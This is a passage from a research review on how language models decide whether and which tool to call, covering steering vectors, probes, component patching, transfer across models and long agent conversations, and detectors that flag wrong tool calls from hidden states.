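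| Tools in the list | Gemma-3-4B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 67 | 75 | 63 |
| 50 | 62 | 60 | 58 |
| 75 | 38 | 47 | 40 |
| 100 | 58 | 47 | 58 |
| 150 | 20 | 23 | 25 |

Under the first-token rule, steering still scores 90% to 100% with 150 tools, so the start of the tool name is usually right. Two of the models did better with 100 tools than with 75, so the particular names in a list probably matter as well as its length. The test is also lenient, because each vector is built from a single request and tested on another with similar wording.

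Wu and colleagues also shuffled the names among the tools' functions. In five of seven models, steering then followed the name listed for a function in the prompt, rather than the name a reader would expect for it, so the vector's link to a name depends on the prompt in those models.

### The arguments that follow

After a switch, the model usually writes arguments of the kind the new tool takes, even when they don't fit the user's request. When Gemma-3-4B was asked to set an alarm for 7 a.m. but steered to get_directions, it wrote a route from "current location" to "nearest hospital". When steered to get_stock_price, Gemma-3-4B wrote the ticker AAPL and Llama-3.1-8B made up the ticker ALRM.

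The steering vector doesn't need to contain any information about arguments for the model to produce arguments with the right structure. Wu and colleagues tested this by writing the target tool's name into the prompt, without steering, and letting the model continue. Across 30 pairs, the arguments had the right structure 70% of the time in Gemma-3-4B, 27% in Qwen3-4B and 53% in Llama-3.1-8B. With steering, the figures were 70%, 23% and 43%, and Llama's gap disappeared in the pairs where steering had changed the name. Close agreement is expected because steering after the last layer changes only the first token.

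A vector meant to change a tool call's argument from "Tokyo" to "Paris" while keeping the same tool failed in all 30 trials on Gemma-3-4B. But the vector was added at the last prompt token, several tokens before the model writes the city, so the result is weak evidence about whether arguments have directions of their own.

### Does the vector only raise the score of the name?

Steering after the last layer can only change the scores of possible first tokens. Adding a bonus directly to the score of the target tool's name would have the same effect, and it would not show how the network represents a choice. Wu and colleagues therefore also steered at earlier layers, where the change still has to pass through the rest of the network.

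Write u_a and u_b for the output weights of the two names' first tokens. Apart from the final rescaling, adding a vector d to the hidden state at any layer directly changes the target's lead over the source by

(u_b − u_a) · d.

We call u_b − u_a the output direction. If d is perpendicular to it, the direct effect is zero, and d can cause a switch only through its effect on later layers. No layers remain after the last one, so removing d's component along the output direction there must eliminate the effect, though doing so at a middle layer may not.

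They compared four vectors of equal length on the renamed list, where each name starts with a different token. The table shows the number of switches in 210 pairs. The middle layers are layer 20 of 34 in Gemma, 24 of 36 in Qwen and 16 of 32 in Llama.

| Model and layer | Steering vector | Steering vector without its output part | Output direction alone | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, middle | 108 | 101 | 37 | 1 |
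| Gemma-3-4B, last | 187 | 1 | 210 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B, middle | 123 | 103 | 69 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, last | 188 | 2 | 210 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, middle | 63 | 60 | 9 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, last | 165 | 1 | 210 | 1 |

At the last layer, the output direction alone switches every pair, and the steering vector without it switches almost none. The ICML abstract by Wu and colleagues reported essentially this result and concluded that the effect is concentrated along the target's output weights. This holds only near the output. In the middle layers, removing the output direction from the steering vector hardly matters, and the output direction alone does much worse than the full steering vector.

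A stricter version removed the output weights of all 15 names, in case the vector worked by lowering the scores of competing names. On the original list, the number of switches at the middle layer stayed at 91 in Gemma and fell from 122 to 112 in Qwen and from 54 to 52 in Llama. Later layers must therefore turn some other part of the vector into a name.

This is visible only in a narrow range of layers. Below the middle of the network, none of the vectors has much effect. By layer 23, three layers above Gemma's middle layer, the output direction already switches more pairs than the steering vector (203 against 170). Steering works better at the last layer than at the middle layers (165 to 188 switches against 63 to 123), but the last layer is also where steering reveals least about how the model chose the tool.

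Base models are harder to steer than instruction-tuned ones. On the original list, the success rate at the last layer was 27% for base Gemma-3-4B and 56% for the tuned version, and 43% for base Llama-3.1-8B and 60% for the tuned version. The tuned models' steering vectors also align 1.5 to 1.9 times as closely with the output direction. This fits the idea that instruction tuning ties an existing representation more closely to the words that express it, though other changes could contribute.

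### How much of the choice lies along one direction

A vector can switch the tool even if the model normally relies on something else. To see how much the model itself uses the steering direction, Wu and colleagues took two prompts of equal length that ask for different tools and computed the difference between their hidden states,

δ = h_b − h_a.

They split δ into a part along the steering direction, which they had built from other requests, and a remainder. They added each part separately to the first prompt's state and measured what fraction of the gap between the two prompts' first-token scores it closed.

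At layer 24 of Qwen3-4B, adding all of δ closed 70% of the gap. Adding only the part along the steering direction closed 52%, and adding only the remainder closed 24%. At layer 20 of Gemma-3-4B, the three figures were 76%, 35% and 20%. Across five models and the 29 layers where δ had a clear effect, the part along the steering direction had 30% to 84% of δ's effect, and the remainder had 17% to 49%. A random vector of the same length as the part along the steering direction closed less than 9% of the gap at every layer.

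So the difference between two averages captures much, but not all, of what separates two real requests. Some of the rest may be specific to those requests, such as a city name that makes one tool more plausible. The claim in an earlier version of the paper that a single direction encodes the choice between each pair of tools is therefore too strong.

### Heads and layers that carry the choice

Wu and colleagues looked for the components responsible for the choice of tool by patching every attention head and MLP in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, one at a time, between requests for two different tools. They averaged the effects over ten pairs of tools.

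In Gemma, two attention heads in layer 17 stand out. Replacing one lowered the correct tool's score by 6.5, and replacing the other lowered it by 3.7. The three strongest heads together had an effect of 12.6, compared with 4.7 for the three strongest MLPs. No heads stand out this way in Qwen, where the top three heads and top three MLPs had almost equal effects (0.96 and 1.05).

Attention heads account for 80% of the summed effects in Gemma and 88% in Qwen, mainly because they far outnumber the MLPs. Gemma has 272 heads and 34 MLPs, and Qwen has 1,152 heads and 36 MLPs. The average MLP has about twice the effect of the average head in Gemma and about four times the effect in Qwen.

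A second experiment patched a whole layer's attention or MLP output, either at the words of the request or at the last prompt token. At the request, the first layer's MLP in Gemma accounted for 34% of the gap between the two tools. At the last prompt token, the largest effects came from attention in layer 23 of Gemma (44%) and layer 24 of Qwen (41%). This suggests that attention brings information about the requested tool to the end of the prompt roughly two-thirds of the way through the layers.

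Qwen's steering results fit this account well. On the original list, adding a steering vector switched 8 of 210 pairs at layer 21 and 125 at layer 24. A vector added earlier may have little effect because the information that attention brings in afterwards still favours the original tool. The match is looser in Gemma, where steering at layer 20 already switched 92 pairs. The layer 17 heads also look less dominant here, since all attention in that layer accounts for only 11% of the gap. However, one experiment measures the correct tool's score, while the other measures the gap between two tools.

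Gong and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's decision whether to call a tool also forms at the last prompt token just before layer 24, but in this case MLPs contributed most of the final rise. Models may settle whether to call and which tool to name at a similar depth but through different components. This comparison is only suggestive because the models and measures differ.

In most runs of both models, the last MLP's output lowered the score of the leading tool relative to the other one. Wu and colleagues note that earlier research has described neurons in late layers that reduce the score of the most likely token, so this is probably a general way of reducing confidence that has little to do with tools.

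Sparse features were a poor guide to whether a model could be steered. At layer 15 of Gemma-3-270M, the base version had 77 features that each responded to only one of the 15 tools, and the instruction-tuned version had 16, but steering worked in neither version.

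## Do the results hold for other tasks, other models and long agent runs?

Most of the signals described so far come from narrow set-ups. Gong and colleagues built their tool-call vector from requests with ten verbs and one file-writing tool, and Sun and colleagues trained their necessity probe on 15 small artificial environments. Applying the same vector or probe unchanged to new tasks tests whether the model reuses the same direction. Repeating the procedure on another model is a weaker test, because it shows only that the other model has its own direction that works similarly.

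### Reading the need for a tool on new tasks

Sun and colleagues trained the probe on three of the five environments for each kind of need, then tested it on all five. For computational scale, for example, they might train it on calculations, statistics and counting, then test it on those plus matrices and prime numbers. In all six models, accuracy and the number of tool calls stayed close to the results with a probe trained on every environment. They conclude that the probe learns general signals rather than shortcuts specific to one environment.

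However, three of the five test environments were also used in training, so a probe that failed on the other two could still look good overall. The reported results also include only the balance between accuracy and number of calls, not the AUROC on the new environments. For Llama-3.3-70B, this balance hardly depends on the probe. The probe acts by choosing the opening sentence of the answer, and that sentence has little effect on this model, which made between 2,804 and 2,976 calls regardless of the probe's cut-off.

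They report no test that trains on one kind of need for a tool, such as arithmetic, and tests on another, such as factual knowledge. That test would show whether the model has one signal that it will fail at a task or a separate signal for each kind of task.

The closest test uses six public sets of factual questions, which Qwen3-4B-Instruct could answer with or without a search tool. For each set, the table compares the AUROC of a new probe trained on questions from that set with the AUROC of the original probe, applied without retraining. Bamboogle supplied 63 test questions, and the other sets supplied 250 each.

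| Question set | New probe | Original probe | Change with the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.640 | 0.695 | +0.055 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.000 |
| NQ | 0.746 | 0.731 | −0.015 |
| TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.787 | −0.048 |
| HotpotQA | 0.798 | 0.742 | −0.056 |
| Bamboogle | 0.802 | 0.675 | −0.127 |

The original probe fell from 0.948 on its own benchmark to 0.74 on the new data set. The new probes average only 0.77, so most of the drop seems to come from the questions rather than from the move to a new data set, although the new probes also had fewer training examples. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that need was much harder to read on factual questions than on arithmetic. Sun and colleagues' benchmark may make knowledge look easier to assess than it is, because its hard questions are about invented people and events, whose unfamiliar names give a hint that real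 but obscure facts often don't.

For tasks that chain three dependent tool calls, separate probes trained on 180 examples reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97 in five models and 0.80 in Llama-3.3-70B. The paper attributes the lower value to noisy labels, arguing that this model makes too few calls on such tasks. That explanation is doubtful if the labels come from runs without tools, as they do in the main experiment, because the model's calling habits can't affect those labels.

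### New tools, and requests without a verb

Gong and colleagues tested their vector in Qwen3-8B on three new tools, which searched the web, ran SQL database queries and sent emails. The prompts again came in pairs that differed only in the verb, with new verbs such as "retrieve", "execute" and "dispatch".

For each tool, they kept the direction of the coding vector but changed its length. They used separate training pairs to measure how far apart the hidden states for calls and for text lie in the new domain, and stretched or shrank the vector to match. With μ_Δ for the coding vector and L for the distance in the new domain, the change is

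h′ = h ± L · μ_Δ / |μ_Δ|.

The table shows the share of 100 held-out pairs in which the decision flipped and how far the marker's logit moved as a fraction of the natural gap between the two kinds of prompt.

| Tool | Text turned into calls (%) | Shift in logit | Calls turned into text (%) | Shift in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 100 | 0.93 | 100 | 0.75 |
| SQL | 100 | 0.79 | 100 | 0.77 |
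| Email | 100 | 0.91 | 100 | 1.30 |

The direction flipped all 600 decisions, while a random vector of the same length flipped none, so the direction is not specific to writing files or to the original verbs. In steering experiments by Chen et al. and Wang et al., vectors from one set of tools also worked on others.

The result is less general than a row of 100s suggests. The new prompts changed only the tool, the task and the verb, and kept the coding prompts' scaffold of a single tool and a single user message. Refitting the vector's length also requires labelled examples from each new domain, which could be used to compute a new vector instead. Gong and colleagues don't report how often the vector flips decisions in these domains at its original length, or its angle to a vector built from each domain's own examples. Either figure would show how much the domains share.

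To test requests without an action verb, they wrote 600 questions and statements about code, facts, databases and web services, in forms such as "Is it true that …?" and "I haven't gotten to … yet". These imply that a tool would help but don't tell the model to do anything. From those that led Qwen3-8B to call a tool, they took up to ten for each combination of domain and phrasing, 160 in all. Subtracting the vector at its original length stopped 93.1% of these calls. At one and a half times the original length, it stopped all of them, and a random vector of that length stopped 16.2%.

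The vector's effect thus doesn't require the wording of the original requests. But this test only removed calls. It doesn't show whether adding the vector would produce calls on requests of this type that the model answers in text, and simply disturbing the model can remove calls more easily than it can produce them.

Tool vectors, which affect the choice of tool, also still work after some changes to the task. Wu and colleagues removed five tools from their list of 15, or added five, and used the vectors from the original list. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B still switched tools in 18 to 20 of 20 sampled pairs. This count probably covers only the first token of the tool's name, since the full-name rates on the original list were 56% and 71%. Building the vectors from paraphrased requests, such as "Is it raining in Tokyo?" instead of "What is the weather in Tokyo?", made almost no difference. Steering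 was less successful with indirect requests such as "Should I bring a jacket to Oslo?"

### The same procedure on seven models

Gong and colleagues repeated their analysis on six more models: two from Qwen3, two from its successor Qwen3.5, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and IBM's Granite-3.3-8B. Each model had its own 500 prompt pairs, verbs and vector. For Qwen3.5-4B and Mistral, the pairs came from customer-service conversations in the telecom part of τ²-bench instead of programming tasks.

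In the table, "new domains" is the average flip rate for web search, SQL and email after the vector's length was refitted. "No verb" is the share of calls that the vector stopped when used at its original length. The last column compares features more active on analysis prompts with those more active on execution prompts. A value above 1 means that suppression contributes more to the vector than promotion does.

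| Model | Layer used (of total) | Sufficiency | Necessity | New domains (%) | No verb (%) | Suppression against promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26 (36) | 0.97 | 0.71 | 87.7 | 100.0 | 3.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 (36) | 1.03 | 1.04 | 100.0 | 93.1 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34 (40) | 0.97 | 0.84 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 2.41 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 31 (32) | 0.84 | 0.61 | 91.1 | 100.0 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31 (32) | 0.92 | 0.88 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.30 |
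| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 25 (40) | 0.90 | 0.76 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.61 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 35 (40) | 0.81 | 0.72 | 43.0 | 35.5 | 2.11 |

Every model has a vector that changes the call decision on held-out prompts of the type it came from. Copying the whole hidden state at the chosen layer restored the call on 93.5% of analysis prompts in Granite and on at least 99% in the other models.

Granite's vector transfers much less well, and its two low figures may have different causes. On requests without a verb, the vector was mostly too short. At one and a half times its length, it stopped 88.5% of calls, compared with 27.5% for a random vector of that length. In the new domains, the length had already been refitted and still only 43.0% of decisions flipped, so here the direction itself fits poorly. The late layer can't fully explain this, since Qwen3-14B's vector comes from a similar depth and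 flipped every decision. The 43.0% is also an average over three domains and over adding and subtracting the vector, so we can't tell from it where the failures lie.

Some of the 100% values on requests without a verb also need careful interpretation. The only random control used a vector one and a half times the normal length, which stopped 73.8% of calls in Qwen3.5-9B, 44.7% in Qwen3-14B and 5.4% in Mistral. Calls on such requests are evidently easy to disrupt in some models, and in those models the original vector's success is weaker evidence that its specific direction matters.

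### How much of the mechanism recurs?

Gong and colleagues conclude that the functional organisation of the call decision is stable across the seven models, although the layers and components differ. The evidence for a controllable direction is strong, but there is weaker evidence that each model forms its decision in the same way.

One reason is the depth of the intervention. In both Qwen3.5 models, the vector is added at the last of 32 layers, where it has almost no computation left to influence. Wu and colleagues showed for tool names that a vector added after the last layer can work simply by raising a word's score, and the same may be true of the call marker here. In five of the seven models, the logit lens shows a clear preference for the marker on execution prompts before the layer where the vector acts. In Granite, this preference appears at layer 16 and the vector acts at layer 35.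 The vector acts before the preference appears only in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, so those are the only models where it changes a decision that isn't yet visible in the marker's score.

The last column of the table is above 1 for every model, which fits the suppression account. The strength of the suppression varies, with analysis-side features carrying 77% of the total in Qwen3-4B and 57% in Qwen3.5-9B. But the account also depends on the scaffold creating a default to call, and Gong and colleagues analyzed the scaffold's parts only in Qwen3-8B. We don't know whether the other six models call a tool when nothing suppresses the call.

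In all seven models, a linear probe at the last prompt token could separate execution from analysis requests with an AUROC above 0.9 after the first or second layer. The type of request is therefore readable long before the layers that control the call, which matters for anyone using probes.

The size of a model also seems to affect how concentrated the computation is. In four Qwen3 models, the automated search method ACDC selected a core of 18 to 20 components. Gong and colleagues then replaced the outputs of this core on execution prompts with those from analysis prompts and measured how much of the gap between the two disappeared:

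| Model | Components in the core | Gap removed (%) | Gap closed by random components (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18 | 98 | 88 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18 | 83 | 87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 60 | 98 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 41 | 96 |

The decision depends almost entirely on the core in the smallest model, but more than half of it survives without the core in the largest. The last column reports the opposite experiment, in which random sets of components are copied from execution runs into analysis runs. In the two larger models, these random sets do nearly as well as the selected core. Some decline in dependence on the core is expected, since larger models have more components to spread the computation across, but a circuit found in a small model is still a poor guide to what a large one relies on.

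### Moving a vector from one model to another

None of these results involves giving one model's vector to another. Wu and colleagues tried to transfer a vector between model families and failed.

This is expected, because nothing in training makes the 500th number in a Gemma hidden state mean the same as the 500th number in a Llama hidden state. A direction that means "call the search tool" in one model is therefore arbitrary in another. Hidden states also often differ in length, with 2,560 numbers in Qwen3-4B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Two models might still arrange their tools in similar patterns, but using that similarity would require fitting a translation between their hidden states.

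Instruction tuning starts from the base model's weights, and at middle layers the tool vectors of Gemma-3-4B's base and tuned versions are largely interchangeable. At the last layer, only the base model's vectors work well on the other version. They identified the tool from the tuned model's states 52% of the time, close to the 55% for the tuned model's own vectors. The tuned model's vectors identified the tool from the base model's states 31% of the time, compared with 57% for the base model's own vectors and 20% for guessing.

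Even this transfer was much weaker when each version used its own prompt template instead of a shared one. A tool vector thus partly encodes the format of the prompt, as Chen and colleagues also found when they moved a vector between headings and JSON calls. A developer who changes the model or its template should expect to rebuild the vectors.

### Decisions within long conversations

An agent usually decides from a long prompt, which by its tenth step contains a company policy, dozens of tools, the customer's messages and the results of earlier calls. Gong and colleagues tested their vector on single decisions in such prompts, taken from recorded τ²-bench conversations. For Qwen3-8B, these prompts had 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and offered 16 to 43 tools. They reused the vector from the one-tool coding prompts without changing or rescaling it.

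The table shows the flip rates for up to 200 decisions in each direction. The control is a random vector of the same length. The Qwen results come from telecom conversations, and the Mistral and Granite results come from retail ones.

| Model | Calls suppressed (%) | Random vector (%) | Calls induced (%) | Random vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3 | 0.5 | 83.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7 | 1.5 | 70.0 | 0.0 |
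| Qwen3-14B | 97.0 | 8.0 | 73.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3 | 17.3 | 69.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 75.0 | 0.5 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 95.5 | 2.0 | 45.0 | 0.0 |

The random vectors have so little effect that the result clearly depends on the vector's direction. Any effect is notable, since these prompts bear little resemblance to the ones used to make most of the vectors. But control is far less complete than on short prompts, and the imbalance between removing and adding calls differs between models. Steering left nearly two-thirds of the calls in place for Qwen3-8B, the model on which Gong and colleagues worked out the mechanism. This was the highest share for any model. For Qwen3.5-4B, steering removed most calls but rarely added new ones, even though the vector came from telecom conversations. Gong and colleagues summarise each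 model by the average of the two rates, which is 47.9% for Qwen3.5-4B and hides this difference.

The logits may explain why the vector fails to change some decisions. On the short coding prompts, adding it raised the marker's average logit by 7.4, and every text answer became a call. In the long conversations, adding it raised the logit by 19.4, yet 30% of the text answers remained. The marker must have started much further behind the leading word in those answers, which makes sense if replying to the customer is the obvious next step. Subtracting the vector in the long conversations lowered the logit by 5.6, somewhat less than the 7.5 on coding prompts, and most calls remained.

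A longer vector might flip more decisions, as it did for Granite on requests without a verb. The conversation tests used only the original length, so they don't show whether the direction fits poorly or the vector was too short.

Hidden states also carried information about the choice of tool in long conversations. Wu and colleagues trained a linear probe on hidden states from multi-turn runs in the airline part of τ-bench to predict the model's next call. All the tools there concern flights and reservations, so the general topic can't reveal which one comes next. The probe did better than two controls, one with shuffled labels and one with noise. These controls guard against a probe that merely fits chance patterns, but they don't rule out that the next call is predictable from the conversation itself. If an agent has just looked up a customer's booking and the customer wants to cancel it,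 the next step is obvious, and a classifier that saw only the text might predict it too.

In a related test, Wu and colleagues steered between tools specific to the airline setting and switched the full tool name in 52% of pairs in Gemma-3-4B and 44% in Qwen3-4B. So the vectors distinguish tools within one topic to some extent, but this test didn't take place inside a running conversation.

### From single decisions to whole runs

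Changing one decision differs from controlling an agent over a whole run. In the τ²-bench experiment, Gong and colleagues look only at the next token and then stop. A model prevented from calling a tool may write a sentence to the customer and make the same call one turn later. It may also start a call and fill it with useless arguments.

Small failure rates add up as well. Qwen3-14B gave up 97% of its calls under steering, the best figure in the table. If each of 20 attempted calls had an independent 97% chance of being blocked, all 20 would be blocked with probability

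0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54,

so at least one call would get through in about 46% of runs. Real attempts aren't independent, and a conversation that resists steering once may resist it every time. The true figure could be higher or lower, and only complete runs would reveal it.

Wu and colleagues ran one such test with a different intervention. In 20 airline tasks, they replaced the tool the model had chosen with the one whose vector was nearest to the hidden state. Depending on the model, this changed the success rate by between −30 and +5 points, or from six fewer solved tasks to one more. A signal that identifies the right tool more often than chance on single requests can still lower the success rate when it determines the tool at every step. Wu and colleagues describe steering inside agent loops as untested.

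The heading experiments of Chen and colleagues come closest to filling this gap, because they applied steering at every step of complete solutions, which often contained several tool calls. But the problems were self-contained, with no customer, policy or long history of earlier actions.

### Which models the evidence covers

Researchers have tried to change whether a model calls a tool by altering its hidden states, in open-weight models from 0.5 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-0.5B, where steering had no effect) to 70 billion (Llama-3.1-70B, in the heading study). Experiments of this kind on the choice of tool cover models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both probed models of up to 70 billion parameters for whether a tool is needed. The most detailed accounts of the mechanism, though, are based on much smaller models (Qwen3-8B for the call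 decision, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B for the choice of tool).

Within this range, the signals don't get weaker as models grow. The necessity probe was weakest in the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and steering switched the model's choice of tool far more often in Gemma-3-27B than in Gemma-3-1B. The ACDC results suggest that the computation spreads more widely in larger models, so a direction may remain easy to find in a large model even where no small circuit exists.

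Most of these models are ordinary dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token. Exceptions include GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model, and Qwen3.5, in which only some layers use full attention. Esakkiraja and colleagues only probed GPT-OSS-20B, but Chen and colleagues raised and lowered its call rate by steering it.

Running models without reasoning limits how far the results generalize more than the choice of architecture does. Gong and colleagues switched off Qwen3-8B's reasoning, and Chen and colleagues bypassed reasoning in their call-rate experiments. Agents often reason at length before each action. The steering evidence for that case comes mainly from Esakkiraja and colleagues, who applied the vector throughout the reasoning of two models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B.

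The nearest evidence on proprietary frontier models is Lindsey and colleagues' study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether to answer a factual question. Boppana and colleagues probed two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Neither study examined tool calls. None of these experiments can establish whether frontier models have a similar direction for calling tools, though they may well, since smaller models from several developers reliably do. The Granite result also shows that even among models of about 8 billion parameters, a vector that works on familiar prompts may fail on new ones.

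## Can the signals catch or correct bad calls?

An application with access to a model's hidden states could use them to flag a call that is probably wrong, or to change the model's decision before anything runs. Flagging is less demanding because the signal doesn't have to cause the call. It only has to distinguish wrong calls from correct ones more accurately, or with less computation, than the probabilities the model already computes.

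Before the model writes a call, a detector has only the prompt, so it can flag a request that is hard to match to a tool. Once the call is written, the detector can also flag a wrong argument, and the application can still hold the call back because no outside software has run it.

### Warnings before the call is written

Wu and colleagues base their warning on tool vectors, the average hidden states they also use for steering. They measure the cosine similarity between a new request's hidden state and each tool's vector, then take the gap between the two highest values. For example, similarities of 0.95 to get_weather and 0.94 to search_web give a gap of 0.01. The model chose the wrong tool more often when the gap was small.

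They compared the gap with three signals from the model's output probabilities on BFCL. The first-token margin is how far the most likely tool name leads the runner-up, judged by the first token of each. The full-name margin is the same lead for the complete names. The third signal is the log-probability of the name the model wrote, which is available only after the model has written it. The table shows how well each signal ranked wrong calls above correct ones.

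| Model | Calls (errors) | Similarity gap (AUROC) | First-token margin | Full-name margin | Name as written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 495 (20) | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 496 (13) | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 455 (61) | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 469 (16) | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

The gap clearly beat the first-token margin in three models, and its small lead in Qwen could be due to chance. It did about as well as the full-name margin, which scored higher in both Gemma models and lower in the other two, but none of these differences exceeded the noise. The hidden state therefore provided no better warning than the output probabilities could, but the warning was faster to compute. Computing the gap adds less than a tenth of a millisecond to processing the prompt, whereas scoring every full name takes more than twice as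 long as processing the prompt.

These values are imprecise because there are so few errors. The 95% interval for Gemma-3-12B runs from 0.64 to 0.90. Because errors are rare, acting on a warning can also mean stopping many correct calls. If the gaps for Gemma-3-4B's correct and wrong calls followed two bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.76, a cut-off that caught 10 of the 20 errors would also stop about 75 correct calls. Wu and colleagues only rank the calls and don't set a cut-off.

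### Warnings after the call is written

*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small neural network trained to estimate the probability that a finished call contains an error. Its inputs are the hidden states from the language model's last layer at the start of the tool's name, across the arguments and at the closing bracket. If the probability is too high, the application can block the call, ask the user to confirm it or have the model try again.

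They took 2,411 examples per model from a public collection of tool-use conversations about everyday calculations, such as loan payments and body mass index. They removed the reference call from each conversation, let the model write its own, and marked the new call wrong if the tool's name or any argument differed from the reference. They list five kinds of error: a tool that doesn't exist, an unsuitable tool, an invalid argument, a missing argument, and "tool bypass", in which the model produces the result itself without calling a tool. They use a single classifier for all five, although a bypass contains no call tokens for it to read.

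The classifier correctly judged 86% of responses from GPT-OSS-20B, 73% from Llama-3.1-8B and 74% from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Healy and colleagues got better results with a simpler check, which ran each request three times and flagged calls that disagreed. It was right 93.5% to 95% of the time, but it requires several runs per request, whereas the classifier uses states the model has already computed.

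Even the 73% and 74% may be less impressive than they seem. The repeated runs imply that about 24% of calls were wrong in GPT-OSS and Llama, and about 11% in Qwen. If the classifier faced the same mixture, approving every call would have been right about 76% of the time for GPT-OSS and Llama and 89% for Qwen, and only the GPT-OSS classifier would have done better. It is also unclear how many wrong calls the classifier catches. Recall should be the share of wrong calls it flags, but the reported recall equals the accuracy in all three models. That always happens when recall is averaged over correct and wrong calls in proportion to their numbers, and would otherwise be a coincidence.

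Repeated runs can't catch an error that the model makes every time. In a follow-up study, Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues, including three authors of the earlier study, tested agreement among five runs and token log-probabilities across seven models (*Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?*). These checks reached an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.62, so their value varies greatly between experiments. Attention patterns may also help flag bad calls. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.900 for a detector based on them in Mistral 7B, the best result among the models tested.

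*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* covers 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Its probes read the hidden state at the last token of the finished call, at every fifth layer. BFCL's checker labeled the responses and sorted the errors into six kinds: output that software can't parse, an argument of the wrong data type, an invented tool or argument name, an unneeded call, a missing argument, and a plausible but wrong value. Each probe was trained on 70% of a model's 750 responses and tested on the rest.

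Among models that wrote at least about 80% of their calls correctly, most probes had an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers. Probes on 70-billion-parameter models scored about 0.06 higher on average than those on models with around 8 billion. Probes usually worked best in the middle to late layers, so Healy and colleagues may have lost some accuracy by using the last layer. Among nine models of about 8 billion parameters, differences in tool-calling skill explained less than 1% of the variation in AUROC.

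Ordinary software can catch some of these errors without a probe, by rejecting a call that it can't parse or one with a missing argument or an invented name. A probe would be most useful for wrong values of the right type, which pass such checks, but the overall AUROC doesn't separate these errors from the ones software can catch.

To test whether the probes recognise errors in general, the study trained them on some kinds of error and tested them on others. For example, it trained them on wrong values and missing arguments, then tested them on wrong data types and invented names. For many models, the AUROC stayed above 0.75, and larger models again scored 0.05 to 0.10 higher. This is evidence that the probes had not just learned one type of mistake.

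The new errors still came from the same benchmark. BFCL includes Python, Java and JavaScript functions, and if a model fails more often in one language, a probe can score well on any kind of error by detecting that language. Healy and colleagues also drew their training and test examples from one collection. A stricter test would use tools from a data set not used to train the probe. There are also few errors to test on, since a model with 80% accuracy makes only about 45 on the 225 test items.

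### Turning a probe's verdict into an opening sentence

When a signal warns that a call is unneeded, the model can be steered to answer directly. Sun and colleagues' method, Probe&Prefill, does this with the probe that predicts whether a model would fail without tools. If the probe's estimate is below a cut-off, the application starts the model's response with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it starts the response with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model then continues the response and may still do the opposite. The method doesn't edit the hidden state, so it is a form of prompting guided by a probe. Reading the probe takes under 0.7 milliseconds.

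At τ = 0.5, Probe&Prefill cut tool calls by 38% across six models and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The reduction was larger on easy tasks, as it should be, with 0.66 fewer calls per task compared with 0.24 fewer on hard ones. Telling the models that tools are expensive cut nearly as many calls overall but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. On tasks that chain three tool calls, Probe&Prefill cut up to 75% of calls in the Qwen models without lowering accuracy.

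The average includes two Llama models whose accuracy moved in opposite directions, falling from 79.5% to 69.7% in Llama-3.1-8B and rising from 83.1% to 88.3% in Llama-3.3-70B. The probe's verdicts explain little of either change, because both persisted at τ = 0.1, where the application prompts the model to use a tool on many more tasks. Merely starting the response with a sentence seems to disrupt the smaller model and help the larger one. Sun and colleagues also tried forcing the response to begin as either a tool call or a final answer. At τ = 0.3, this cut Llama-3.1-8B's calls by about 20% and lowered its accuracy by 1.6 points.

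They then replaced the probe with three measures of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's own confidence, using the same two sentences. The measures were the probability of a call token, the model's "yes" or "no" when asked whether it could do the task without a tool, and a confidence score from 0 to 100 that the model stated. The table gives accuracy and calls per task, with similar numbers of calls in each column where possible.

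| Source of the verdict | Many calls | Fewer calls | Few calls | Fewest calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 90.4% / 0.76 | 88.5% / 0.58 | 84.8% / 0.46 | 74.7% / 0.29 |
| "Yes" or "no" | 87.1% / 0.76 | 85.5% / 0.62 | 81.4% / 0.50 | 77.5% / 0.36 |
| Call token | 85.6% / 0.76 | 82.9% / 0.60 | 78.4% / 0.45 | 75.2% / 0.32 |
| Stated confidence | 89.5% / 1.03 | 89.5% / 1.03 | 82.4% / 0.52 | 78.2% / 0.36 |

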